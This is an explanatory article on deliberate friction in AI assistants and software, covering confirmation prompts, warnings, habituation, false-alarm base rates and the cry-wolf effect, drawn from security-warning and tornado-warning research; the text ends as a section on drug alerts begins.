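# Deliberate friction in AI assistants: when warnings and disagreement help, and when users tune them out

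## What is deliberate friction, and how can we tell whether it works?

Deliberate friction is a step, delay, question or objection that designers add to software so that users consider a choice before going on. For example, suppose a user asks an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions such as running commands or sending messages on a user's behalf, to tidy a laptop. Before deleting a folder, the agent asks "Proceed?" It has already asked this thirty-nine times that day, and the user has clicked yes every time. The question is meant to prevent the deletion of a folder that should be kept, but it can do so only if the user still reads it.

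Software companies usually try to remove friction because customers and employees like things to be easy. But MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* recommends adding "speed bumps" to work that uses generative AI, to make people stop and think, because people tend to fixate on an AI system's text even when they know it may contain errors.

### Four forms

A confirmation prompt, such as "Proceed?", is a request that the user approve or refuse an action before the assistant carries it out. A warning is a message that a particular action or answer may cause harm. For example, an email assistant might draft a reply and add that the link in the original message leads to a suspected scam site. Dissent is an assistant's stated disagreement with the user's view, plan or request, such as telling someone who wants help moving all their savings into a single share that the plan is too risky. The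 last form, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function, requires the user to do some thinking before accepting an answer. For example, a homework assistant might hold back its solution until the student has typed an attempt.

One message can combine several of these. For example, "This folder holds files you changed an hour ago, and deletion is permanent. Proceed?" is both a warning and a confirmation prompt.

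The forms also differ in how hard they are to ignore. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* puts security messages on a scale from passive to active. The scale runs from an icon that changes colour, which the user may never look at, to a warning that the user must respond to before carrying on. The small print under a chatbot's text box, advising people to check its answers, is very near the passive end.

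### Where the idea came from, and the case against it

Interface designers long assumed that less effort is always better. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, trace the opposing view to research on "microboundaries", small obstacles that interrupt automatic behaviour and give people a moment to reflect. Designers of digital-wellbeing tools took up the idea with time limits and lockouts, and others proposed hurdles before people share news online. Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction*, then applied it to AI, arguing against the standard advice in behavioural science to "make it easy". They point out that Amazon's one-click purchase removes the pause in which a shopper might reconsider. Their model of positive friction has two axes. One runs from holding back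 an action to prompting one, and the other from serving a goal the person already has to opening up possibilities they had not considered. Holding back an action to serve an existing goal is self-control, as when X (formerly Twitter) prompts users to read an article before posting it. Holding back an action to open up possibilities means breaking a habit, as when the writing tool Grammarly highlights gendered pronouns that a writer may have used without thinking. Tesla prompts an action that serves an existing goal when it requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel while the car steers. Journals prompt an action that opens up possibilities when they make scholars spell out what AI contributed to a paper, which sacrifices some efficiency for exploration. The model helps designers decide what purpose a friction should serve, but it doesn't give them a way to test whether the friction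 works.

The case against friction is that it wastes time, annoys people and drives some of them away. Chen and Gero had 24 people write eight short texts each: one with an ordinary chatbot, one with no AI, and one with each of six chatbots made deliberately harder to use. One of the six hid its reply unless the user held down four keys at the corners of the keyboard. Another refused prompts of under twenty words and sent back about half as many words as it received. People took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot, and the twenty-word rule added another 3.41. All six designs were slower on average than writing without AI, and all six raised frustration. One participant got round the word minimum by typing strings of repeated letters. But people did feel that the resulting text was more their own. Companies worry about users leaving. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings*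 lists two business goals for the redesign of a Firefox warning: user safety and keeping users from switching to another browser. In Mozilla's survey, 10 to 11.3% of people who saw Chrome's version of the warning said they would try another browser, against 4.7 to 8.5% for the new Firefox one. Someone who switches may reach the same dangerous page anyway. These drawbacks vary a good deal with the design. MIT Sloan describes a writing task at the consulting firm Accenture in which a medium amount of friction made employees look more carefully at AI text without slowing them much. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) adds that friction should be "legible", meaning that users should understand why the assistant is asking them to pause.

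### Why a user may pass over it

Before a warning changes what someone does, that person must attend to it, understand it, believe it and be motivated to act on it. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) set out these stages for workplace hazards, and Cranor adapted them to computer security. For most purposes, they can be reduced to three possible failures: the user does not notice the friction, does not understand it, or judges it not worth heeding.

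Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, observed all three in one laboratory experiment. Sixty people thought they were taking part in a study of online shopping. They bought paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from eBay, and the researchers then emailed them fake messages about the orders, with links to imitation login pages. Fifty of the sixty used browsers that displayed some kind of warning about those pages.

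One of the warnings, in Internet Explorer, could take five seconds to appear, and any keystroke dismissed it. Six of the ten people assigned to it missed it at least once because they were looking at the keyboard or the login box. Interrupting users would fix this by preventing them from continuing by accident. Some people also misunderstood the warnings. Of the 47 who noticed one, 27 understood that it had to do with giving information to fraudulent sites. One participant thought there was "a lot of security because the items were cheap". Interrupting such a person more forcefully would achieve little, but plain wording that names the danger and the next step helps.

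Of the people who saw the warning and went ahead, all but three said they did not trust it. Several had seen similar messages on harmless sites, and one remarked, "Oh, I always ignore those." Getting these people to heed warnings requires making the warnings right more often or less inconvenient to follow, rather than using a bigger box or simpler words.

The user with the forty prompts could be failing in any of these ways. They may click before reading, since repetition alone weakens attention. They may read the prompt but not understand the file path it shows. Or they may understand it and reason that the agent has been right all thirty-nine times before, which is not unreasonable. A designer who misjudges the cause will fix the wrong thing. One way to find the cause is to ask people on the spot. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues,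 2018) surveyed over 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users this way about why they had heeded or ignored a real warning.

Cranor would have the designer first ask whether a person needs to decide at all. Early antivirus programs prompted the user about every virus they found, while later ones quarantined the file automatically. Similarly, an agent has less need to ask "Proceed?" if it moves folders to a bin from which the user can recover them.

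### Accepting too much and accepting too little

Friction is supposed to improve decisions, and a decision about an AI system's output can go wrong in two ways. Overreliance is accepting the AI's output or action when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that reliance is something people do, whereas trust is a state of mind. Someone short of time, for example, may accept an answer they do not much trust.

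| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Looking only at the bottom row can easily mislead a designer. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, 5 of which would do harm, and compare three imaginary users.

| User | Harmful requests approved (of 5) | Harmless requests refused (of 95) | Approval rate | Correct decisions |
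|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 5 | 0 | 100% | 95% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 95 | 0% | 5% |
| Reads and judges | 1 | 3 | 93% | 96% |

A prompt frightening enough to make users behave like the one in the second row eliminates overreliance, but it also stops the agent from doing any work, so its owner would save time by switching it off. Of the three users, only the third benefits from the prompt, despite letting one harmful request through.

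The two-by-two table leaves out what the user would have decided alone. If a doctor and an AI system independently make the same wrong diagnosis, the table counts it as overreliance, though the AI didn't change the doctor's mind. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. In 20 of them, people gave their own answer, saw the AI's, then gave a final one. Researchers can then count how often people switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and how often they kept a right answer despite bad advice. This method is better suited to studying advice than confirmation prompts, because users seldom have a first answer to record before a prompt appears.

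### What to measure

The adherence rate is the share of warnings after which the user does what the warning advises. The click-through rate is the share that users dismiss in order to continue. When those are the only two options, the two rates add up to 100%. Both are easy to collect from software logs, but they need careful interpretation because users can adhere to a warning without understanding it. For example, two people in the phishing experiment counted as adherent because they closed the warning, but they thought the website was broken and went back to the email to click the link again four or five times. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues acknowledge this problem in *Improving SSL Warnings*. At Google, they wanted users to understand a warning, and treated adherence as the goal to fall back on when understanding failed.

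A click-through is just as ambiguous. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, note that the user may not have read the warning, or may have read it and reasonably decided it was wrong. The ideal click-through rate therefore depends on how many of the warnings are correct. For browser malware warnings, nearly all of which are correct, the ideal rate is close to zero.

Decision accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct, and 16 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review report it. When danger is rare, users who behave very differently can have similar accuracy. In the example above, the user who approves everything scores 95%, and the one who catches four out of five harmful requests scores 96%. Overreliance and under-reliance therefore need to be reported separately.

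Studies should measure time alongside all of these, because a prompt that improves decisions slightly and doubles the length of every task may not be worth having. The effect of waiting can also be mistaken for the effect of thinking. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) addresses this by comparing two groups who wait about equally long for AI help, only one of which has to engage with the task to unlock it.

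The approval rate, the share of an agent's requests that the user approves, is the figure most likely to mislead. Let $h$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $o$ the share of those harmful requests that the user approves, and $u$ the share of harmless requests that the user refuses. Then

$$\text{approval rate} = (1-h)(1-u) + h\,o$$

The agent's log gives the left-hand side but none of the three quantities on the right. Suppose a user approves 95 requests out of 100. If 5 were harmful, the user may have refused those 5, or may have refused 5 harmless ones and approved every harmful one. If none were harmful, all 5 refusals were mistakes. If 20 were harmful, the user approved at least 15 of them. Raees and Papangelis make the same objection to the "agreement fraction", the share of decisions in which people agree with an AI's advice. Eight of their 22 studies use this measure.

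Someone has to find out which requests were harmful, either by checking them all afterwards, which is slow, or by running a seeded test. In a seeded test, the tester places known errors or dangers among ordinary cases and sees whether the user catches them. If a user approves 18 out of 20 planted harmful requests, $o$ is about 90% for dangers of that kind, whatever the overall approval rate. Planted harmless requests can be used to estimate $u$ in the same way. A seeded test covers only the dangers that the tester thought of, and a user who suspects a test may look harder than usual. Even so, it can help tell a careful user from an inattentive one who approves everything. The log of thirty-nine approvals can't, because a careful user would also have approved every request if all thirty-nine folders were rubbish.

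## Why do people stop noticing a warning that repeats?

A user who sees "Proceed?" forty times in a day may end up clicking yes without reading it. One likely cause is habituation, the weakening of a response to a stimulus because the stimulus keeps repeating. It is among the simplest forms of learning, and biologists have found it in single-celled organisms, insects, fish, rats and human infants. It is usually useful, because an animal that kept reacting to every rustle in the grass would have little energy left for real threats. But it also weakens people's response to a repeated warning when no harm has followed it so far.

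### How habituation works

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain habituation with Groves and Thompson's 1970 theory. When someone first sees a warning, the brain forms a model of what it looks like. When another warning appears, the brain automatically and unconsciously compares it with that model. If the two are similar, the brain responds less, and the person relies on memory rather than on what is on the screen. Each further match strengthens the model, so the response keeps shrinking.

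The theory also predicts two ways for attention to return. Memories fade, so a warning that hasn't appeared for a while matches the model less well, and people pay more attention when it reappears. Psychologists call this recovery. People also respond more strongly to a warning that looks different from the model, which psychologists call sensitisation. "Polymorphic" warnings use this effect by changing how they look each time.

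Habituation is easy to confuse with habit. A habit is an action someone has learned to perform on a cue because it gets them something, such as clicking yes to get back to work. Habituation requires no action or reward, and people don't choose it. The user with the forty prompts probably has both, so it would be unfair to blame all of the clicking on laziness.

Neuroscientists still disagree about why neurons respond less to a repeated image. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, describe two accounts. One is that neurons need time to recover after responding, and the other is that the brain responds less to whatever it expects to see. Experimenters have found that the drop depends partly on how often people expect an image to repeat, which supports the second account. Both may be true. If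 expectation matters, a prompt that appears before every action may be especially easy to tune out.

### Brain scans and eye movements

Researchers used to infer habituation from behaviour, for example when people who ignored a warning said they had seen it before. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) looked for it directly by measuring brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further with later showings.

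Kirwan and colleagues measured this decline by showing 22 people in a brain scanner 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screens, six times each, for three seconds at a time. Activity in the visual areas fell steadily across all six showings. Warnings drew a stronger response than ordinary screens in the anterior insula, an area that other researchers have linked to the anticipation of bad events, but that response faded at a similar rate. An alarming message therefore gets more attention at first but loses it about as quickly. Activity rose in some areas that neuroscientists associate with a wandering mind. To check that people weren't just getting tired, the researchers mixed in 20 screens that appeared only once. In nearly every area, these drew a stronger response than the sixth showing of the repeated images.

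Viewing images in a scanner for fifteen minutes is very different from a week at work, so Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people aged 19 to 29 at the same time each day for five days and tracked their eye movements. Half of the 40 warnings always looked the same, and the other half came in four versions: with a symbol, on a red background, jiggling, or zooming in. Each warning appeared four times a day.

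People's eyes came to rest on an image 9.1 times on average on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. By the paper's statistical estimates, the count for an average warning fell by about 0.76 over its four showings in a day and rose by about 0.37 by the next morning. Roughly half of the day's loss was therefore recovered overnight, and the remaining losses built up. In the brain scans, the researchers could detect recovery on the second, third and fourth days but not on the fifth.

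Within a day, people tuned out warnings more slowly when the appearance changed. Their eyes rested on about 0.31 fewer points with each showing of a fixed warning, and about 0.20 fewer with each showing of a changing one. The researchers had also expected attention to recover more overnight for changing warnings than for fixed ones, but they found no sign of this in the scans or the eye movements.

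These measurements don't show whether the lost attention does any harm. Drivers need only a glance to recognise a stop sign, and they still stop. Someone who has seen a warning many times might likewise look at it less and still do the right thing. To find out, Vance and colleagues needed to watch people make decisions.

### Three weeks in an app store

The researchers recruited students from a range of subjects at a US university, who received course credit and up to $40. The students believed they were helping with a study of how people rank apps. Every weekday for three weeks, they visited an online app store, chose three of the ten apps on offer, installed them on their own Android phones and ranked them. The researchers had secretly built the store, which displayed a warning before each installation listing the permissions the app requested.

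The written instructions told students not to download any app that asked for one of four permissions: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, or selling the user's web-browsing data. Students had to pass a short quiz on this list before they could start. The instructions also warned that anyone who reviewed too many dangerous apps might lose the course credit.

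Of the 134 students who began, the analysis included the 102 who took part for at least seven days. Together they saw 7,248 warnings, just under five per person per day, and 2,695 of those warnings included a forbidden permission. For 55 students the warning always looked the same, while for the other 47 its design changed each time it appeared. There were 16 designs, half of them animated, and a new set of four came into use every four days.

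Both groups began by refusing 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the students who saw the fixed design were refusing 55%, while those who saw the changing design were refusing 76%.

The decline per warning was small. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical student with the fixed design starts with odds of about 8 to 1 of refusing a risky app, and each warning that the student sees lowers those odds by about 2.7%. After $n$ warnings,

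$$\text{odds of refusing} \approx 8 \times e^{-0.027n}$$

After three weeks at just under five warnings a day, or about 71 warnings, the odds of refusing a risky app fall to 1.2 to 1. That is a 54% chance of refusing, very close to what the researchers observed. With the changing design, each warning lowers the odds by only about 1.2%. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would refuse the next risky app, though this estimate is much less certain than the others.

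Many of the students passed over the warnings and let risky permissions through, and misunderstanding is the least likely reason. They had passed the quiz, and at the end they rated their concern about the four risky permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2 for the safe ones.

Inattention is harder to separate from judgement. None of the risky apps did any damage, so students may have concluded that the warnings were not worth heeding. Vance and colleagues reply that this was true for both groups, yet the group with the changing design went on refusing far more apps. Their reply is sound for the gap of 21 percentage points between the groups, which must have something to do with the warning's appearance. But the changing group's refusal rate also fell by 11 points, which could reflect slower habituation, a reasonable guess that the apps were safe, or boredom with a daily chore.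 The setting was also somewhat artificial, since the researchers assigned the task and made up the four permissions.

### When the text changes and people miss it

An agent's prompts usually look the same except for the one line the user needs to read, such as the name of the folder the agent wants to delete. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people still notice such a line after many repetitions.

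Researchers paid 872 online workers to answer the same pop-up box as many times as they could in five minutes. At first, the box showed only a count of how many times the worker had dismissed it, and only the "yes" button worked. After two and a half minutes, an instruction replaced the count: "Press the No option below to finish this study early." Anyone who read it could stop working and still collect the full payment.

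With the plain box, only 14% of people pressed "no" the first time the instruction appeared, and 61% never pressed it, even though the instruction switched to capital letters halfway through the remaining time. Printing the instruction in yellow on black, like an industrial safety label, raised the 14% figure by just one point. Designs that briefly blocked the "yes" button did much better. One lit up the instruction and made the user wait, another made the user sweep the mouse across it, and a third made the user type it out. Between 43% and 73% of people noticed the instruction at once with designs of this kind, and typing did best.

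These designs slow people down. The median user took 37 seconds to get past the first mouse-sweep box. With practice this fell below five seconds, but the sweep still added three or four seconds to every box. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also point out that people who found the blocked button annoying had more reason to try "no", which may have made the designs look more effective than they are. The line of text had been useless up to that point, so people had good reason to stop reading it, just as they would with a folder name that has been harmless thirty-nine times.

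Everyone in that experiment had already seen many boxes, so it could not show how much of the failure came from repetition. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with groups who saw the box only once or a few times before the text changed. With the plain box, the share of people who responded to the change fell to about a third as repetition increased. The share did not fall with the two designs that made people sweep over or type the text, and the researchers described these designs as apparently resilient to habituation.

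Busse, Fahl and colleagues then repeated part of this study with the original software (*Replication*, 2019). The table shows the share of people in each study who followed the new instruction the first time it appeared, calculated from the counts that Busse and colleagues list for both.

| Boxes seen before the change | Plain box, 2014 | Plain box, replication | Mouse sweep, 2014 | Mouse sweep, replication |
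|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

The replication supported the main finding that people notice less after more repetitions, and the sweep beat the plain box every time. It did not support the claim that the sweep is resilient, because noticing fell from 55% to 37%, although that was still better than the plain box after a single showing. In the top row, more than half of the people with a plain box missed the instruction after seeing only one earlier box, so repetition worsens a problem that exists almost from the start.

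In all of these studies, a careless click had little consequence for participants. Busse and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 1,236 people, in which some could lose money. Participants learned that messages signed by the University of Bonn were safe and those signed "Unknown" were not, then decided which messages to open. In the paid groups, each safe message they opened added 2.5 or 10 cents to a bonus of up to 50 cents, and opening an unsafe one lost them the whole bonus. The share of wrong choices was 12 to 14 percentage points lower in the paid groups than in the unpaid ones. People can apparently work against habituation when they have a reason to, even though it may be involuntary.

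With a plain box, starting with a run of twenty safe messages raised the share of wrong choices by 16 percentage points, and the mouse sweep cancelled almost all of that increase. But people who started with the long run had less reason to expect danger, because unsafe messages were much rarer for them, and they had also seen more boxes. The experiment can't show how much each contributed to the increase.

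### How harmless messages wear out the serious ones

If the brain compares each new message with a stored model, people can tune out a warning the first time they see it because it looks like other messages they see often. Researchers call this generalisation. Software companies make it more likely by asking developers, in their design guidelines, to keep dialog boxes consistent in look and feel.

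In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested this with 600 online workers who sorted pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, workers had to click "continue" on a small box showing their score. At some point, a security warning appeared instead, apparently set off by an outside website. Some workers saw it after their first picture, before any score box, and others after dismissing 14 score boxes.

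Two of the warnings looked much like the score box: a website's request for the user's location and a request to install a browser add-on. About 25% of people who had seen no score boxes clicked through each of these. After 14 score boxes, about 46% clicked through the location request and about 39% clicked through the add-on request. Two other messages looked quite different from the score box. One offered to save a program file, and the other to open a spreadsheet containing macros, small programs that can carry malicious code. The researchers found no significant change in how often people clicked through these.

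Tiredness does not seem to explain the result. Some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck in place of a warning, and they reacted to it no faster after 14 score boxes than after none. However, the four messages differed in what they asked for as well as in how they looked, which weakens the comparison. Even at the start, only about 3% of people clicked through the unfamiliar-looking message for the program file, and about 13% clicked through the one for the spreadsheet. People may be warier of unexpected files than of location requests. A better test would put the same request in two different-looking boxes. The evidence for the add-on request is also weak, because it only just reached statistical significance on a one-sided test.

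People may carry over what they do from one dialog box to another, as well as what they see. In *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues suggest, as part of a plan for a follow-up study, that users develop a script of moving the mouse to the button, clicking and carrying on. A warning that users dismiss with a slider would interrupt that script even if they had stopped looking at the words.

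*The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later journal article with the same main title, reports three more experiments, two in the field and one with fMRI. Habituation to ordinary notifications again spread to security warnings. Changing how the warnings looked reduced the effect, and so did changing how users responded to them. The article also argues that the spread is unconscious, and so can affect people who are able to tell a warning from a notification when asked.

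None of these experiments involved an AI assistant, but assistants have features that should make the problem worse. In a chat window, a joke, a summary, a routine caveat and a serious warning may all appear in the same typeface and the same kind of box. An agent may use identical prompts to ask whether it can list the files in a folder and whether it can delete them. If habituation spreads here as it did in the Batman experiment, the user will partly ignore even the first dangerous request of the day, whether or not any earlier prompts involved deletion.

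### How far a change of appearance helps

The app-store experiment is the best evidence that varying a warning's appearance changes what people do, and its difference of 21 percentage points is large. But the changing design only slowed the decline. If the trend in the researchers' model continued, which nobody has tested, students who saw the changing design would also fall to about 55% after roughly 160 warnings. That would take nearly seven weeks at the app store's rate but only four days at forty prompts a day, and perhaps less, since people would have less time to recover between prompts. The experiment also lasted only three weeks, while people use the same software for years. Over that time, they might learn all sixteen designs, or learn that a new design means nothing.

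A warning design that varies at random gives users no information about the danger. In the app store, the warning changed in the same way whether an app requested permission to adjust the volume or to sell the user's browsing history. Students who noticed an unusual border still had to read the list to learn whether anything was wrong. An assistant could instead save unusual designs for unusual danger, so that the change carried some information. This would also fit the *Fog of Warnings* results, in which warnings did better when they looked different from routine messages. It would work only while such warnings stayed rare, because users would soon come to see a frequent red box as routine.

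Constantly varying a warning has drawbacks for careful users too. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini, 2023) cites research in which a standard table, modelled on nutrition labels, helped people compare privacy policies. Someone who reads an agent's prompts will similarly want the file path in the same place each time. The paper also describes a study of a privacy bot whose users became habituated to its prompts but felt more confident using it as it grew familiar. Users may also find it harder to spot a fake warning if the genuine one never looks the same twice.

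Vance, who worked on both the app-store and the Batman experiments, tells designers first to be "as judicious as possible with the number of warnings they present" and puts novelty second (Bolkan, 2018, *Research*, in the magazine Campus Technology).

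## When is it reasonable to ignore a warning?

Some people who click past a warning have read it, thought about it and decided that it is probably wrong. They may well be right. Let $p$ be the chance that the warning is true, $L$ the loss that the user avoids by heeding a true one, and $c$ the cost of heeding it, including the time it takes and anything useful the user gives up. Heeding pays when

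$$p \times L > c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose an agent warns that a folder it is about to delete may hold the only copy of some files. Looking inside takes two minutes. If the user could replace the files in ten minutes, looking is worthwhile only if the warning has more than a 20% chance of being true. If replacing them would take five hours, a chance of 0.7% is enough.

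### How often a warning is true

Warnings about rare dangers are usually false, even when the detector is fairly good. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The detector catches 90% of the harmful actions, giving 9 true warnings. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 harmless ones, giving about 50 false alarms. Only 9 of the roughly 59 warnings, or about 15%, are true.

More generally, let $h$ again be the share of actions that are harmful, $d$ the share of harmful actions that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of harmless actions that it wrongly flags. Then

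$$p = \frac{h\,d}{h\,d + (1-h)\,f}$$

The table shows how $p$ changes with the detector and the danger. The last column gives the smallest loss that would justify a two-minute check, assuming the check always reveals the truth.

| Harmful actions per 1,000 | Harmless actions wrongly flagged | True warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are true | A two-minute check pays if the loss exceeds |
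|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% | 13 minutes |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% | 4 minutes |
| 1 | 5% | 0.9 | 50 | 2% | 1 hour 53 minutes |

The first and third rows use the same detector and differ only in the base rate, which is how often the danger occurs among all the cases checked. Improving the detector's catch rate would hardly help in the third row, because even if it caught every harmful action, only about 2% of its warnings would be true. Cutting false alarms helps much more, as does running the detector only on the kinds of action that are more likely to do harm.

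The calculation is different for someone who only reads the warning. If the message shows the folder's name, a two-second glance may be enough to recognize most false alarms. At a 15% chance of danger, two seconds of reading saves time on average if the loss would take more than 13 seconds to repair. It is therefore often reasonable to dismiss a warning after reading it, but much less often without reading it. The exception is a warning whose text doesn't help the reader tell real dangers from false alarms.

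### Herley's case against security advice

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Microsoft researcher Herley compared the time computer security advice takes with the time it saves, and concluded that users are usually right to reject it. Herley imagined an attack that hits 1% of users a year, where each victim loses ten hours. That averages six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes more than a second a day to follow would waste more time than the attack, even if it prevented every case.

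Following security advice can take time worth far more than the losses it would prevent. Herley estimated American losses from phishing at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online, which is less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage. If all of them spent a minute a day inspecting web addresses, the time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage, over 250 times the losses. Banks also refunded most victims, so users had even less to gain. Herley argues that experts who warn people tend to describe the worst outcome, while users respond to the average one. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing in a year, so a victim's loss was about 270 times the average across all users.

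One of Herley's examples is the certificate error, a browser warning that a website cannot properly prove its identity. Herley found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone from harm. Nearly all the errors came from legitimate sites with expired or badly configured certificates. But phishing sites seldom triggered these warnings because, according to Herley, attackers preferred to use no certificate rather than risk a warning. The warnings may therefore have prevented attacks that nobody could count. Comparing the burden of a precaution with the losses that remain while it is in place leaves out the losses it prevents, although this matters less for advice that almost everyone ignores.

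Users may also misjudge when it is reasonable to ignore a warning, because personal experience is a poor guide to rare events. If 2% of an agent's prompts concerned a harmful deletion, a user would still have about a 45% chance of seeing thirty-nine harmless ones in a row, but a user who approved forty without checking would more likely than not allow at least one harmful deletion. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a study of tornado warnings, describes two biases that make this worse. People tend to think they are less exposed to a risk than others are, and they focus on the small chance of harm in the near future rather than the larger chance over a long period.

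Averages also don't reflect how much a large loss can matter to the person who suffers it. People buy house insurance even though the premiums exceed the average payout, because losing a house would ruin them. Similarly, a user might spend more time protecting ten years of family photographs than the expected loss would justify.

Finally, the user may not be the one who gets hurt. An employee who lets an agent email a customer list to the wrong address violates the customers' privacy but may lose nothing, so for the employee $L$ is small and the warning is a nuisance. This matters a great deal in medicine, where a doctor spends time on the warning but the patient bears the risk. It doesn't justify the phishing advice, because Herley's total already included the banks' losses.

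### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

An alarm's silence is also informative, so Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes two responses. Compliance means acting on an alarm when it sounds, while reliance, in Meyer's narrower sense, means taking no precautions while it is silent. If an agent flags risky commands, a user complies by stopping to check a flagged command and relies by letting unflagged commands run unread.

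Ideally, compliance would depend only on how often warnings are correct, and reliance only on how often unflagged actions are safe. These rates can be very different. In the first row of the table above, 15% of warnings are true, yet about 99.9% of unflagged actions are harmless, so a user could sensibly be sceptical of the warnings while trusting the system almost completely when it gives none. False alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance.

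In practice, false alarms damage both compliance and reliance. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students do a joystick tracking task while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. A fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

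When a true alarm sounded, students with the perfect alarm responded in 0.41 seconds on average and those with the miss-prone alarm in 0.37, so misses did not reduce compliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone alarm took 1.69 seconds, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also did worse at the tracking task than students with no alarm, even while their own alarm was silent, which suggests that they kept glancing at the gauge unnecessarily. Across all failures, they took more than twice as long to respond as students with no alarm. The groups had only seven or eight people each, and failures occurred in half the trials, far more often than most real dangers do.

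Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found the same asymmetry with less extreme alarms. Sixty students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3, with a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat" before each grid. In two of the groups, green cues were right 90% of the time, but red cues were right 95% of the time for one group and 75% for the other. The group with the less accurate red cues gave the green cues no detectable weight, although both groups' green cues were equally accurate. The students learned after every grid whether they had been right, so the result doesn't seem to depend on false alarms being easier to notice than misses. The researchers suggest that people may be more afraid of missing a danger, and so stop trusting the absence of a warning as soon as they have any reason to doubt the system.

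Users spend time dismissing an assistant's false alarms, and they may also start checking the unflagged work that the warning system was supposed to let them skip.

People don't always discount bad alarms enough, either. In an earlier experiment by Meyer, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students kept responding throughout the experiment to warnings that carried no information. The students in the blurred-digit experiment made the opposite mistake, and would have scored higher by simply obeying the cues.

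### Does crying wolf put people off the next alarm?

In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, villagers ignore a real alarm after repeated false ones. Tornado warnings in the United States are a good test of whether this happens in practice, because about three-quarters are false alarms and the share varies from place to place.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, when an area's share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and expected injuries 14 to 32% higher. Longer notice saved lives to about the same extent, so they concluded that forecasters couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse. But casualty records don't show whether the victims had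 ignored a warning.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of severe weather in their area. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or other precautions, yet they didn't seem to know that they had more false alarms. About 65% of respondents rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, although over half of warnings were false alarms in most areas, and their ratings did not predict what they did. If false alarms were discouraging people from taking precautions, people weren't able to report it. Some other difference between the counties might explain the result, and Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" in interpreting it. They also note that most earlier research, including work on hurricanes and floods, had found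 no cry-wolf effect.

In surveys of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern states, Lim and colleagues then found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people had taken action. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. After a false alarm, people tended to feel relief and gratitude, and 58% said it would make them more likely to listen next time. However, people were reporting their own actions and intentions, and may have overstated how well they respond to warnings. Nearly a third of respondents also lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false, which reduced the variation in false-alarm rates.

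The evidence on tornadoes is therefore mixed, and the calculation at the start of this section may explain why any effect might be small. Sheltering takes a few minutes and may save a life, so it is worth doing even if most warnings are false. A cry-wolf effect should be stronger when heeding a warning takes more effort and ignoring a real one does less harm, as in the gauge experiment, where every needless check took attention away from the joystick. Many of an AI assistant's warnings are more like the gauge warnings than tornado warnings.

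### Drug alerts that doctors override

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on people who get many warnings, most of them false. When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn that the drug interacts with another one or that the patient has a recorded allergy to it. The doctor can change the prescription or override the warning.

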